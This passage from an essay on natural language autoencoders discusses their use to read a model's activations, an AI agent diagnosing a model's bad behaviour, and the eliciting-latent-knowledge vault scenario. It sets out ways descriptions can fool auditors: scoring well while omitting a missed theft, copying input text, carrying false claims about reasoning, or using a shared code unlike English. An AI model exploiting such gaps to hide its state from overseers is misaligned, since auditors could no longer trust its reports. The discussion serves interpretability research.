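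An AI agent that could read the descriptions discovered why a model had been behaving badly without access to the model's training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. In another test, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then altered the model's activations using the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions have some connection with what the model goes on to do.

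In the vault, this signal would reward a describer for conveying the diamond's state and the viewer's verdict separately, provided the predictor represents both. The reward for doing so might be tiny. Suppose an activation consists only of *d* and *h*, each is equally often +1 and −1, and the two differ in 1 per cent of cases. A describer that reports only *h* lets the reconstructor recover *h* exactly and estimate *d* as 0.98*h*. The remaining error is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, out of a total variation of 2, so the describer could score 98 per cent without ever mentioning a theft that the camera had missed.

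A description can also score well by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions and reconstructs the last one. On average, its descriptions shared a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens (word-parts) with the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system. According to the paper, its other evaluations suggest that this isn't a major problem at present. But for a vault, the equivalent would be a describer that gets most of its score by repeating what the camera shows.

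Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pick out an activation without being true of it. Their example is a description with two parts. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, increases the training penalty only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

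Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. Deleting true claims about the input text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, although the effect was noisy and false claims didn't become rarer with training. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation. They add that nobody tested claims about the model's reasoning in this way. They seem right about what the loss rewards, though true descriptions may often be the easiest way to get close to the right activation.

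For Millikan, the describer and the reconstructor fit the roles of producer and consumer much better than a reporter and its scorer do. Training shaped them together, and the reconstructor succeeds only if the description corresponds to the activation by a rule the two share. By that rule, "the diamond is gone" means that the activation is of a certain kind, and the room matters only through what the activation encodes. Papineau's theory gives the same result if accurate reconstruction is the goal, and Shea's does if it is the task.

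The reconstruction loss doesn't require the shared rule to be English. The pair would score equally well if it used "the diamond is gone" for an activation that represents a safe diamond. The pair's descriptions resemble English because of Claude's summaries and the penalty for drifting from them, and auditors read them as English. The auditors are also consumers of the descriptions, and the words they read have an older history in English, so the same sentence could be true for the reconstructor and false for the auditor.
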